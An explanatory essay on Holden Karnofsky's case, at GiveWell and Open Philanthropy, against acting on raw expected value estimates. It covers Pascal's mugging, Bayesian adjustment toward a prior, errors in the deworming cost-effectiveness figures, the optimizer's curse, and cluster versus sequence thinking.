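# GiveWell and Open Philanthropy on not taking expected value estimates literally

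## What does it mean to take an expected value estimate literally?

Between 2011 and 2018, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that a rough calculation of how much good an action does should not settle what to do, however large the result. He was criticizing donors who compared charities by expected value, the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Like them, he wanted donations to do as much good as possible, but he thought that people who trusted such calculations too readily would do less good.

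GiveWell began in 2007, when Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to research charities and publish recommendations for donors. Its first business plan, quoted in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011), proposed to measure what charities achieved per dollar. Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and Will Crouch (later William MacAskill) launched in Oxford in 2009, asks its members to pledge a share of their income, and in its early years it also ranked charities. Open Philanthropy started in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a GiveWell project to look for good giving beyond well-proven health programmes. It worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 with Karnofsky as its head, and renamed itself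 Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### Expected value and priors

Suppose one charity will certainly save one life, while another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and will otherwise save nobody. To find the expected value of each, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This gives 1 life for the first charity and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the second. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, which uses this example, explains that the standard rule of decision theory therefore favours the second. Ten is only an average, since the second charity has a 99% chance of saving nobody and can never save exactly ten people.

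The example is easy because it supplies the probabilities. A donor has to estimate them, and already has some views before seeing any estimate. A prior is a probability distribution that describes how likely one thinks each possible value of a quantity is before seeing a given estimate of it. In August 2010, in the comments on GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, Karnofsky explained why priors matter. He imagined watching two people fish for an hour, in which one catches ten fish and the other catches one. He would now think the first person is better at fishing, but he would not expect that person to catch ten times as many fish in future, even if he knew nothing about fishing. An hour's catch is partly luck, and few people are ten times as good as their neighbour at such things. Taking the estimate literally would mean expecting the tenfold difference to continue.

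### Pascal's mugging

The mistake is small in the fish example, but it grows with the size of the number. The extreme case is called Pascal's mugging. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) with 7.6 trillion layers, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again. The threat is absurdly improbable, but the stranger can easily add another arrow, and the number of victims grows much faster than the probability shrinks. The expected number of deaths is therefore still enormous, so someone who strictly follows the calculation hands over the money. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial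 intelligence, worried that a machine built to reason this way would do the same, and he offered no solution.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the case with smaller figures and no threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

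Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how much an outcome can be worth to him. One proposed solution is a bounded utility function, which sets a maximum value for any outcome. If Pascal's maximum were the value of a million happy days, then given the probability he assigns to the mugger keeping his promise, no promise would have an expected value of more than a ten-billionth of a happy day, and he would keep his wallet.

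This escape has a drawback, which the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call timidity in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). Near the upper limit on value, there is almost nothing left to gain, so a person with bounded values will refuse to accept even a slightly lower probability of success for a better outcome, however much better it is. Beckstead and Thomas are even more doubtful about a lower limit on how bad things can get, because further years of misery do not seem to matter less as they accumulate. The escape needs such a limit to work against Yudkowsky's version, which involves a threat of deaths.

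Karnofsky kept the scale of value unchanged and instead asked why anyone should accept the mugger's number as an estimate.

### What Karnofsky opposed

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (August 2011) argues against a pattern of argument it calls "explicit expected-value" (EEV) decision-making, which runs roughly as follows: I estimate that a dollar spent on this programme does an amount of good V. My estimate is very rough, but it is as likely to be too low as too high, so V is the expected value of the dollar. Even if the charity running the programme wastes three quarters of its money, a quarter of V is still excellent.

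This counts as EEV, on Karnofsky's definition, because it ranks options by their calculated value and ignores how reliable each calculation is. A rough guess gets the same weight as the result of ten careful trials. One of his examples is a website, the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, whose estimates made political advocacy for foreign aid 8 to 22 times as good an investment as VillageReach, a charity that GiveWell rated highly. Another is the argument, which some people made to GiveWell, that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success, multiplied by the value of the human race, would outweigh everything else. Pascal's mugging is an absurdly extreme case of the same reasoning.

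Everyone agrees that one should correct an estimate that leans towards optimism. Karnofsky makes the stronger claim that one should also correct the "unbiased" estimates in his title, whose errors are as likely to fall on one side as on the other. To get the expected value, one has to move the middle of a rough estimate towards the prior, and further the rougher the estimate is. He called this a Bayesian adjustment, and the post gives a formula for it.

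Some readers took this as an attack on expected value itself. Ord commented that the post perhaps failed to separate the strategy of choosing the option with the highest expected value from the question of how to calculate that value, and that only bad calculation deserved the criticism. Karnofsky accepted the distinction. Later that month, he wrote in the same comments on GiveWell's blog that the language of expected value was "conceptually OK but practically problematic".

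Dario Amodei, who trained as a physicist and had worked out the mathematics for the post, did not think this reduced the disagreement to a technicality. He wrote that expected value was fine as a goal but often a bad thing to work with directly. He compared the attempt to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. How one approximates expected value can change a decision as much as any philosophical view about risk. Karnofsky doubted that Ord agreed with him as much as Ord supposed, because Giving What We Can's published recommendations seemed to rest on raw figures, and he had a particular one in mind.

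### The deworming dispute

In June 2010, GiveWell explained on its blog why it did not recommend Deworm the World or the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) (GiveWell 2010). Both charities help governments treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms, and Giving What We Can placed both at the top of its list. GiveWell thought well of the treatment. But Deworm the World had not answered its emails and SCI would not share a budget, so GiveWell could not tell how much the charities spent on treatment, how much they spent on lobbying governments, or what the lobbying achieved.

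Crouch replied in the comments, starting from a figure of $3.4 per DALY. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life-year, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Each condition has a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death), so a year of blindness, with a weight of 0.6, counts as 0.6 of a DALY. The figure came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and others, and made deworming one of the cheapest known ways to improve health. About 74% of Deworm the World's spending went on technical assistance and on expanding treatment. Even if the other 26% achieved nothing, Crouch said, the cost would rise to $3.4 ÷ 0.74 = $4.6 per DALY, still slightly better than the most favourable figure for tuberculosis treatment, so one could recommend the charity without knowing about the lobbying.

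GiveWell answered that published figures describe programmes that went well under close observation, and that advising a government on deworming differs from deworming children. It also objected to the multiplication, because if the estimates are rough enough, three quarters of a programme that looks twice as good as another can be a worse bet than the whole of the other. Crouch held, in August, that uncertainty counts against a programme only when the donor dislikes risk or when the errors lean towards optimism. Karnofsky disagreed, and explained why with a puzzle about height. Men average 69 inches, with a standard deviation of 3, and a very unreliable measurement puts Alan at 100 inches and Bob at 20. The puzzle is whether half of Alan's height is greater than all of Bob's. Taken literally, the measurements make half of Alan's height greater, by 50 inches to 20. But hardly any man is near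 100 or 20 inches tall, so both are probably of fairly ordinary height, half of Alan's height is about 35 inches, and the sensible bet is on Bob. This holds even if the measurements are not biased in either direction.

Crouch agreed, in the thread under GiveWell's post, that the highest estimates in a table are probably too high, but Giving What We Can and GiveWell still disagreed about how much programmes really differ. Giving What We Can believed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 10,000, and charities running the same programme by a factor of only ten, so the choice of programme matters far more than the choice of charity. GiveWell guessed that error accounted for about as much of the spread in the published figures as real differences did. Its rough first calculation was that a twofold difference in effectiveness between two charities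 could then outweigh a fivefold gap between the estimates for their programmes.

About six weeks after Karnofsky's 2011 post, GiveWell published *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, about an estimate of $3.41 per DALY. Its staff had obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate after months of correspondence with six scholars. Nearly all the benefit came from preventing cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The spreadsheet assumed that about 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had this impairment, and gave it a disability weight of 0.463, almost half as bad as being dead. The correct values were about 0.23% and 0.024. Someone had mistaken a count of children at risk for a count of children affected, and had then applied a number meant for a million children to about 209,000. The weight was wrong because the official list had swapped it with another. Correcting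 these mistakes and two smaller ones raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, so the original estimate had made deworming look nearly 100 times more cost-effective than the corrected one did. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic, partly because it left out lasting effects, and gave its own best estimate as $30 to $80.

Dividing by 0.74 to allow for waste, as Crouch did, gives $441 per DALY on the corrected figure and roughly $41 to $108 on GiveWell's. The tuberculosis treatment that deworming was supposed to beat costs about $5 per DALY. Crouch's allowance raised his cost estimate by about a third, but the figure he started from was too low by a factor of nearly nine even at the favourable end of GiveWell's range.

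It is less clear how much this proves. Crouch called the research extremely valuable and said he would have thought such errors very unlikely, but he concluded only that people should trust this source less and pay for more and better estimates. Beckstead, commenting on the same post, still thought there was a 90% chance that another highly rated figure in the book was free of a hundredfold error, down from perhaps 97%. These are fair replies to anyone who would discard cost-effectiveness estimates altogether. They are weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because the book ranked deworming second among all health interventions and, as a GiveWell staff member pointed out, extreme estimates are where one should expect extreme errors. Donors see the programmes at the top of the ranking, and a programme is more likely to be there if a mistake has made it look better than it is.

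Both organisations still recommended deworming charities. GiveWell (2011) recommended the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative that November, after looking into the charity's results. In *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012), Giving What We Can accepted the corrections, said it was now much less confident in its old figure of around $5 per DALY, and kept recommending both charities.

### Two objections from common sense

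Karnofsky's 2011 post lists ways in which EEV seems to conflict with common sense. In one, you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. EEV then seems to imply that you should let the child drown. A defender of expected value will answer that a wild guess of two lives is not an expected value of two lives, and that a competent calculation would adjust the guess sharply downward. That is right, and Karnofsky could agree, since he defines EEV as the practice of omitting that adjustment.

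The other objection is that EEV creates bad incentives for donors and charities. It gives donors no reward for finding out more. If a rough guess already puts one option far ahead, a costly inquiry into whether that option works at all is hard to justify, even though that is when an inquiry is most needed. Charities, meanwhile, could announce that they worked on whichever programme had the best published figure and disclose nothing that might show they fell short of it. Deworm the World, for example, published no substantive information and still had a top rating from Giving What We Can. A full calculation could in principle account for what an inquiry might reveal and how charities respond to donors' habits, but the calculations GiveWell was criticising did not.

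Karnofsky trusted these intuitions more than the formal framework that follows in the post. He wrote that even if the framework turned out to be flawed, he would probably keep objecting to EEV until somebody answered the intuitions.

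## How does the 2011 Bayesian adjustment work, and does it stop Pascal's mugging?

If a new restaurant has three Yelp reviews, all five stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75, a ranking by average puts the new restaurant first, even though the older one seems the safer bet. In his 2011 GiveWell post, Karnofsky calls this the purest demonstration of the problem with taking estimates literally. He takes his remedy from BeerAdvocate, a site where users rate beers.

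BeerAdvocate averages each beer's real reviews with ten imaginary ones at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. By that rule, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and the older one (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70. The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, so three real reviews move the score only slightly from 3.66, while 200 almost entirely determine it.

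The site gave no reason for choosing ten rather than one or 100. Karnofsky believed it had once used a larger number, and that when it lowered the number, lesser-known beers with high ratings overtook mainstream ones at the top of the list.

### The formula

An estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness does not come with a number of reviews, so Amodei worked out a version that uses the size of the possible error instead. It assumes that the prior is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the estimate error, the spread of possible differences between the estimate and the true value, is normal too and centred on zero. The adjusted value is then an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, in which each counts in proportion to one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

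adjusted value = (m/s² + E/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, E is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. In the post's examples, m is 0 and s is 1, so the formula reduces to E ÷ (1 + e²).

If an estimate of 10 has an error of 1, the adjusted value is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. With an error of 3 it is 10 ÷ 10 = 1, and with an error of 10 it is 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.1. The estimate is unbiased in all three cases, but as the error grows, the adjusted value falls from half the estimate to about a hundredth of it.

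More evidence can make the downward adjustment smaller. If nine independent estimates all come out at 10 and each has an error of 3, their average has an error of only 1, and the adjusted value rises from 1 to 5. Karnofsky therefore gave much more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, an idea he developed further in 2014.

When GiveWell cross-posted the piece to the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky objected that the prior and the evidence in its charts could not both be right. Under this prior, an estimate as high as 10 with an error of 1 should turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Someone who sees one should suspect that the prior is wrong, not average the prior and the estimate. Another reader replied that the numbers were artificial and only showed what the adjustment does. Yudkowsky's objection is a good one for precise estimates far from the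 prior, but it has little force for very rough ones, since an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is not surprising.

### What happens to the mugger

Karnofsky applied the same formula to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the mugger claims that paying him does X units of good, where one unit is the standard deviation of the prior. Karnofsky considered this claim so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so he set the error equal to X. The adjusted value is then X ÷ (1 + X²), which peaks at 0.5 when X is 1. Beyond that point, threatening more victims lowers the adjusted value of paying the mugger. Karnofsky found this intuitive because he thought a threat to harm one person was more plausible than a threat to harm 100, and so should carry more weight.

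He contrasted this with a discount that people often think of as cautious. Someone might assign a 99.99% chance that the mugger's promise of X is worthless and still value it at 0.0001X. Because the percentage stays the same however wild the promise becomes, that value exceeds any amount the mugger demands once X is large enough.

But the formula has the same weakness if the error stays fixed. With an error of 10, the adjusted value is X ÷ 101, which rises in proportion to the claim.

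| Claim (X) | Adjusted value if the error equals X | Adjusted value if the error is always 10 | Value with a flat 99.99% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 9,901 | 100 |

So the protection comes from the assumption about error. With this prior, the adjusted value falls as claims get larger only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. The post assumes this without arguing for it. A mugger's error plausibly does grow this fast, because he can name a bigger number as easily as a smaller one, and the number gives his victim almost no information.

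The assumption matters even more with log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal. These suit quantities that vary by multiples, as cost-effectiveness does, and Karnofsky wrote that his analysis extends to them. The formula does extend to them, but the result about the mugger may not. Suppose the prior centres on 1 with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the error has a standard deviation of three powers of ten, so that estimates are routinely wrong by a factor of 1,000. A claim of 10^10 then shrinks to 10, which seems like a large enough discount. But a claim of 10^100 shrinks only to 10^10, and the mugger can always name a larger number. The adjustment stops him only if the error, measured in powers of ten, keeps growing as his claims grow.

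### Ord's objection to the prior

Ord questioned the other assumption, commenting that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was correct for Pascal's mugging, though he thought explaining why would take him too far off topic. Karnofsky answered that such a prior was a more reasonable approximation than Ord supposed, and that most of his own arguments did not depend on it.

If the error is as large as the claim, Karnofsky is right that the shape of the prior hardly matters. Suppose the claimed value and the error are both a trillion. The mugger is then about equally likely to give that figure whether the true value is 0, 1 or 1,000, so hearing it barely changes what one believed before. As the claim and the error grow together, the adjusted value returns to the mean of the prior, provided that the mean is finite. Many fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more likely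 than under a normal distribution, meet this condition. Others have an infinite mean, because their possible values grow too fast relative to the decline in their probabilities. With a prior like that, a large enough claim can still make paying the mugger look worthwhile.

A mugger's threat, however, is not much like a rough measurement, because either he has magic powers and will do what he says, or he does not. Nearly all the probability is on zero and a tiny amount is on exactly X, with almost none in between. The expected value is then X multiplied by the chance that he is telling the truth, so whether exaggeration helps him depends on how quickly that chance falls as the claim grows. Making the claim ten times as large lowers the expected value if the claim becomes 100 times less likely to be true, but raises it if the claim becomes only five times less likely.

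Under a normal prior, the probability of extreme values falls very quickly with distance from the mean. A value more than ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability of less than one in 10^23, so the mugging fails. But it fails only because the prior had almost ruled out such outcomes before the mugger made his claim, and it is hard to see what could justify so much confidence. Karnofsky based his prior on life experience, which provides a good deal of evidence about ordinary actions but very little about exactly how rare extraordinary ones are.

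The adjustment therefore stops a mugger whose number is a very bad estimate, but not one who makes a definite, improbable claim, unless we have a separate reason to think the probability falls faster than the stakes rise.

The same difference underlies a dispute over Ord's paper on how to allow for the chance that an argument is mistaken. The paper supposes a 90% chance that its own argument is flawed and finds that the argument would still matter a great deal. Karnofsky said this was one of the methods his post opposed. Ord replied that it was perfectly consistent with Bayesian probability but did not use a normal prior. Discounting by a fixed factor is correct if an argument either holds or fails completely, but too weak if the argument produces an estimate that could be wrong by any amount.

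### Where the prior comes from

Ord agreed with adjusting estimates in principle. If someone scores 150 on one IQ test, he wrote, we should expect a lower score on the next, because the population average is 100. He said that Giving What We Can had always informally adjusted its estimates towards a prior, presumably a different one from GiveWell's. The average IQ is well established, but nobody knows the average for charities, and it is not clear which average to use. A deworming charity could start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all altruistic spending.

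David Barry, a reader with no ties to either group, tried to estimate how much the choice matters. He took the published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%, about 1.65 standard deviations better than the median. He then varied how much charities running the same programme differ. In one case, the middle 95% of them span a factor of 10,000, as he understood GiveWell's view. One standard deviation is then a factor of ten, and the typical charity saves a life for 100 × 10^1.65, or about $4,500. If they span only a factor of ten, as he took Giving What We Can to believe, the figure is $260. Factors of 100 and 1,000 give $670 and $1,700.

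Four days later, Barry noticed that he had taken the $100 estimate at face value, when Karnofsky's point was that the published estimate needed adjusting too. Barry's dollar figures are therefore no guide to what these charities cost. They do show that two people can accept the same published estimate and still reach figures that differ seventeenfold, because of an assumption neither has tested.

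Karnofsky wrote that he could not usefully say what the right prior for charity was. He drew on far more information than he could name, he said, and a formal prior that counted only what he could justify might be much less accurate than his gut. As an example, he told Barry that he thought bednets against malaria more promising than deworming, partly because deaths are easier to verify than illness and partly because several trials and national campaigns had found similar results for bednets. These facts bear on how wrong each estimate could be, but he had trouble imagining a formula that took them into account sensibly.

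This fits Amodei's view that explicit expected values are often the wrong level to think at. He said he had intended the mathematics to show that unadjusted estimates mislead, and that using it for an actual calculation was much harder. He would rather ask whether a project improves incentives or strengthens the rule of law, since these lead to good results that nobody can add up.

Another commenter, Jonah S., warned that a donor who does not calculate could miss the options that matter most, because the true values of charitable projects may differ by many orders of magnitude and intuition often misses such differences. Amodei answered that he objected only to treating the result of a calculation as decisive. Karnofsky admitted that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily than a hunch. He hoped that open discussion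 would provide a check on intuition.

In November 2011 GiveWell suggested a rule that donors can follow without writing down a prior. Under it, a charity should meet a minimum bar for estimated cost-effectiveness, and above that bar donors should focus more on how robust the evidence is and less on the size of the estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

In 2019, a former analyst who had been in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models argued that the whole approach requires something donors do not have. The essay, Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, starts from a problem that Smith and Winkler described in 2006. When people choose the option with the highest estimate, its actual value tends to be lower than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

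Suppose 100 charities each save exactly 10 lives for a given sum, and a donor has an unbiased estimate for each, with a standard deviation of 4. On average, the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 20. A donor who picks that charity will save 10 lives, about half the number estimated, because choosing the highest estimate favors charities whose estimates were too high by chance.

Smith and Winkler recommend the same Bayesian adjustment as Karnofsky. A donor who knew that charities hardly differ would have a narrow prior around 10 and would move the estimate of 20 most of the way back to 10. If all the estimates are equally rough and share a prior, the adjustment lowers the expectations without changing the ranking. The donor's choice can change when some estimates are rougher than others, as is normal in philanthropy.

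The former analyst accepted that this works for an organisation with long records of both predicted and measured results. Few donors have such records, and many of the causes that interest them are new. The essay calls the Bayesian adjustment a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a neat solution that turns out to be even harder. It also calls Karnofsky's position odd, because anyone who can draw a prior can use it in a calculation, even if it is poorly justified. If Karnofsky could not do this, perhaps he had no prior and was recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name.

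That seems a fair criticism of the name. It also weakens the claim to have solved Pascal's mugging, because X ÷ (1 + X²) follows only from a particular prior and a particular error. It is a weaker objection to the advice to discount rougher estimates more, because people can follow that advice without knowing exactly how wide the prior is. The essay's own suggestions, such as looking at an opportunity through several models, are close to what Karnofsky was recommending by 2014.

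### GiveWell's discount for deworming

GiveWell eventually wrote down a prior for deworming. The main evidence that deworming children raises their income as adults is one trial in Busia, Kenya, with follow-up surveys about 10, 15 and 20 years later. Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, puts the average effect at 0.109 in log income, or roughly 11%. GiveWell's prior was an increase of about 1%, and its best guess after seeing the trial was about 1.4%. It calculates that best guess by multiplying the trial's result by 13%, which it calls a replicability adjustment.

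There are good reasons for a low prior. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), an outside review, notes that large reviews of other trials find little short-term effect on health, schooling or nutrition, which makes a large effect on income decades later hard to explain. The promise of tablets may also have drawn children into school, and the habit of attending could have raised their incomes even if treating the worms did not.

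A 2018 GiveWell working document, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, shows one way to turn such doubts into a number. Its author estimated how much deworming could raise income through each of three routes (cognition, schooling and weight gain), then used each estimate as a prior and updated it on the Busia trial's result, which was then about 14%. For cognition, the prior ran from −3.5% to 3.7% (a 90% range), while the trial's range was 4.5% to 23%. The updated effect was 2%, or 14% of the trial's figure. Amodei's formula gives almost the same answer, because the prior is so much narrower than the trial's range that it gets nearly seven times the weight. The updated effect was 16% of the trial's figure for schooling and 4% for weight gain. The author chose 16%, the highest of the three, reasoning that only one route has to work.

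This is more explicit than anything in the 2011 post, but it still relies heavily on judgement. The author had not adjusted for the quality of the studies and treated the routes as separate, while acknowledging that they are not. GiveWell later combined the method with a more informal Bayesian update and a qualitative best guess. GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020) gives 5% to 30% as the reasonable range, so the estimated benefit could be less than half or more than double what 13% implies. SoGive used only the method based on routes, because it thought the other two involved too much guesswork.

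In Cohen's update, the adjustment did what Karnofsky wanted. The measured effect seemed to fade, from 0.234 after 10 years to 0.185 after 15 and 0.066 after 20. Cohen adjusted each figure separately and kept 7%, 8% and 19% of them, so the most surprising result was discounted the most. The adjusted effects were 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%, a drop of about a fifth instead of more than two thirds. GiveWell gave this reading half the weight, which lowered the total benefit by another 10%.

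The 13% figure and the extra 10% reduction still appear to be in place. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), a review of its deworming grants in India, did not revisit the assumptions about lifetime income. More generally, GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that sceptical adjustments to key inputs mostly deal with the optimizer's curse, though it has not always made them consistently.

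Such an adjustment corrects only the input it is applied to. GiveWell's model also assumed that, without its funding, children would face the same risk of infection as before any programme began. In Kenya, the share of children with intestinal worms had fallen from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22, and nobody knew how far it would rise again if treatment stopped. In August 2025 GiveWell said that it did not have high confidence that continued deworming was cost-effective and no longer considered it a high priority.

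## Why did Karnofsky prefer several perspectives to one calculation?

Discounting the deworming trial does not correct errors in the parts of a model that nobody thought to question. In June 2014 Karnofsky proposed a broader precaution in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which contrasts two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, one builds a single model of the world, makes a best guess on each question in it, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, one considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and weighs these conclusions against each other, limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count.

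### Vaccines and space colonisation

Karnofsky's example is a choice between two charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The other does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space.

A sequence thinker estimates how many lives a vaccine charity and a research charity each save per dollar. She halves the vaccine estimate because the estimated costs may be too low and the evidence too optimistic, and halves it again because of doubts about the organisation. She cuts the research estimate by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% because of doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better track record.

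These cuts leave a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one 8,000th of the research estimate, so vaccination gains a factor of 2,000 on research. But the number of people who might one day live in space has no comparable limit. If research started 200 billion times ahead, a figure Karnofsky uses elsewhere in the post, its estimate would still be 100 million times larger after the cuts.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts. The vaccine calculation gives a very good result, and she trusts it fairly well. The research calculation gives an even better one, even after all the cuts, but this counts only a little in favour of research because she does not trust the calculation. The better organisation, the experts and the track record all favour vaccination, and she is fairly confident about each, so she chooses vaccination. She gives a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good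 as another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good.

The limit depends on robustness, which is how likely a conclusion is to stay the same given more information or better reasoning. Cluster thinkers do not have to treat uncertain probabilities as low ones, and a robust enough calculation decides the question in both styles of thinking. Many cluster thinkers also practise what Karnofsky calls "regression to normality", which means that the stranger a conclusion is, the more robust the argument for it has to be.

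### The arguments for cluster thinking

One wrong probability can make the result of a long calculation badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, by listing ten conditions and giving each a probability of 50% to 80%, which together imply a chance of success between 0.1% and 11%. If one condition really has a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson overlooked a condition that unlikely, the answer is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Errors can also make an estimate too low, but Karnofsky thought that people with unusual plans more often overrate their chances and forget what could go wrong, so that correcting their errors mostly moves them back towards ordinary behaviour.

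GiveWell later found a suspicious number of this kind in its own work on vaccination. Its model attributed only 2% of young children's diarrhoea deaths in the Indian state of Bihar to rotavirus, compared with 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria, which made the vaccine look almost useless in Bihar. Staff doubted this partly because India gives the vaccine routinely. They noticed the problem by taking an outside perspective, as Karnofsky would expect, but GiveWell thought it should fix the number. In the comments on the 2014 post, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had recommended using several perspectives in this way, rechecking the models' assumptions when they disagree, which still allows a single calculation to determine the decision.

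Karnofsky also appealed to forecasting. Nate Silver, who forecasts elections, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political prediction, both found that good forecasters combine several kinds of information. Karnofsky wrote that if one component of such a system differed from the others by a factor of 10^10, it would probably contain a coding error. But unlike forecasters, donors seldom find out whether they were right, and the effects of charities could vary far more than a vote share, which must lie between 0 and 100%. Robert Wiblin, another commenter, suspected that cluster thinkers would be wrong less often but would make their worst mistakes where the stakes were highest, and so might do less good on average.

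Karnofsky thought sequence thinking sometimes leads to plainly irrational choices. He imagined a drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value. The person should distrust the argument, but would still be drunk when deciding how much to discount it, so it is safer to have a rule that no strange argument can override ordinary caution. Karnofsky thought nearly everyone needs some of this caution, since people easily overestimate their own rationality.

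The example is persuasive partly because jumping could be fatal and staying put does no harm. A donor who picks the more unusual of two charities usually risks only the donation. Karnofsky rightly allowed for this difference in a related point about ends and means, arguing that the more harm an action does now, the more robust the case for its distant benefits should be. He blamed some violent fanaticism on people who let one overriding goal justify everything. He admitted that cluster thinking is an incomplete defence, because fanatics can overrate how robust their theory is, and respect for what is normal can protect bad customs.

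Karnofsky also expected most of a donation's impact to come from effects that nobody foresees. A list of possible outcomes can't include these, but he thought expert opinion often predicts "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point", and that common moral rules tend to have good effects nobody planned. This is plausible, though he gave no data for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect them.

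He also compared unfamiliar subjects to an efficient market, in which skilled people have already found most of the good opportunities. An amateur who thinks a share is underpriced should assume this opinion is worthless, however large the potential profit. Karnofsky thought people should be just as wary of their unusual conclusions about subjects they barely know. The comparison is weaker for charity, because nobody profits from finding a neglected one.

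Karnofsky also argued that sequence thinkers tend to settle on a best guess and act on it when they should look for reasons to change it. Their models often depend on a few numbers that are very hard to learn more about, such as the value of space colonisation. Cluster thinking makes uncertain decisions look close, so learning more about any of several factors could change the choice. He expected this argument to convince the fewest readers, because he found it hard to give good examples.

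### When to use a single model

Karnofsky nevertheless believed that the world needs more of both cluster thinking and sequence thinking, but especially sequence thinking. He thought most people defer far too much to what is normal, and that following a chain of reasoning wherever it leads is a good way to find ideas that conventional wisdom would reject. He had at first resisted the case for letting more people migrate for work and some effective altruists' worries about global catastrophes. Both seemed to him to rest on naive logic until he learned how much research was behind them.

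A single model is also easier to criticise, because other people can point to the step they reject. Karnofsky observed that sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but end up understanding it better, while cluster thinkers start with reasonable opinions and improve less.

Helen Toner, commenting on GiveWell's post, pointed out that someone who replaces each refuted argument with a new one may be rationalising. Karnofsky replied that he often could not tell the difference and made mistakes in both directions. Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. He thought a good cluster thinker who loses one of ten arguments should re-examine the other nine, because a person in that position can feel that nothing has changed.

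Karnofsky's rule was to use sequence thinking to generate and investigate ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He made an exception for new ideas that are promising but probably flawed, because acting on one can be worthwhile if this leads people to test and improve it and does not get in the way of better bets. He had started GiveWell in this spirit, expecting many of its early beliefs to be wrong. For an organisation that influences a lot of money, he thought the same reasoning supported backing several causes at once, even if their assumptions contradict each other, and Open Philanthropy later did this.

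### The formal model

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to express this mathematically. He compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business he knows little about goes public. He guesses the chance of that is 60% and cautiously lowers it to 50%. Both bets then have an expected value of $50, but he thinks the second bet's expected value should count for less.

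In the paper, each perspective is a model that gives an expected value, *e*. A better version of the model, with its mistakes corrected and missing factors added, might give a different one, and *u* is the standard deviation of the values it might give. If these possible values follow normal distributions and the models are uncorrelated, the combined expected value is

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

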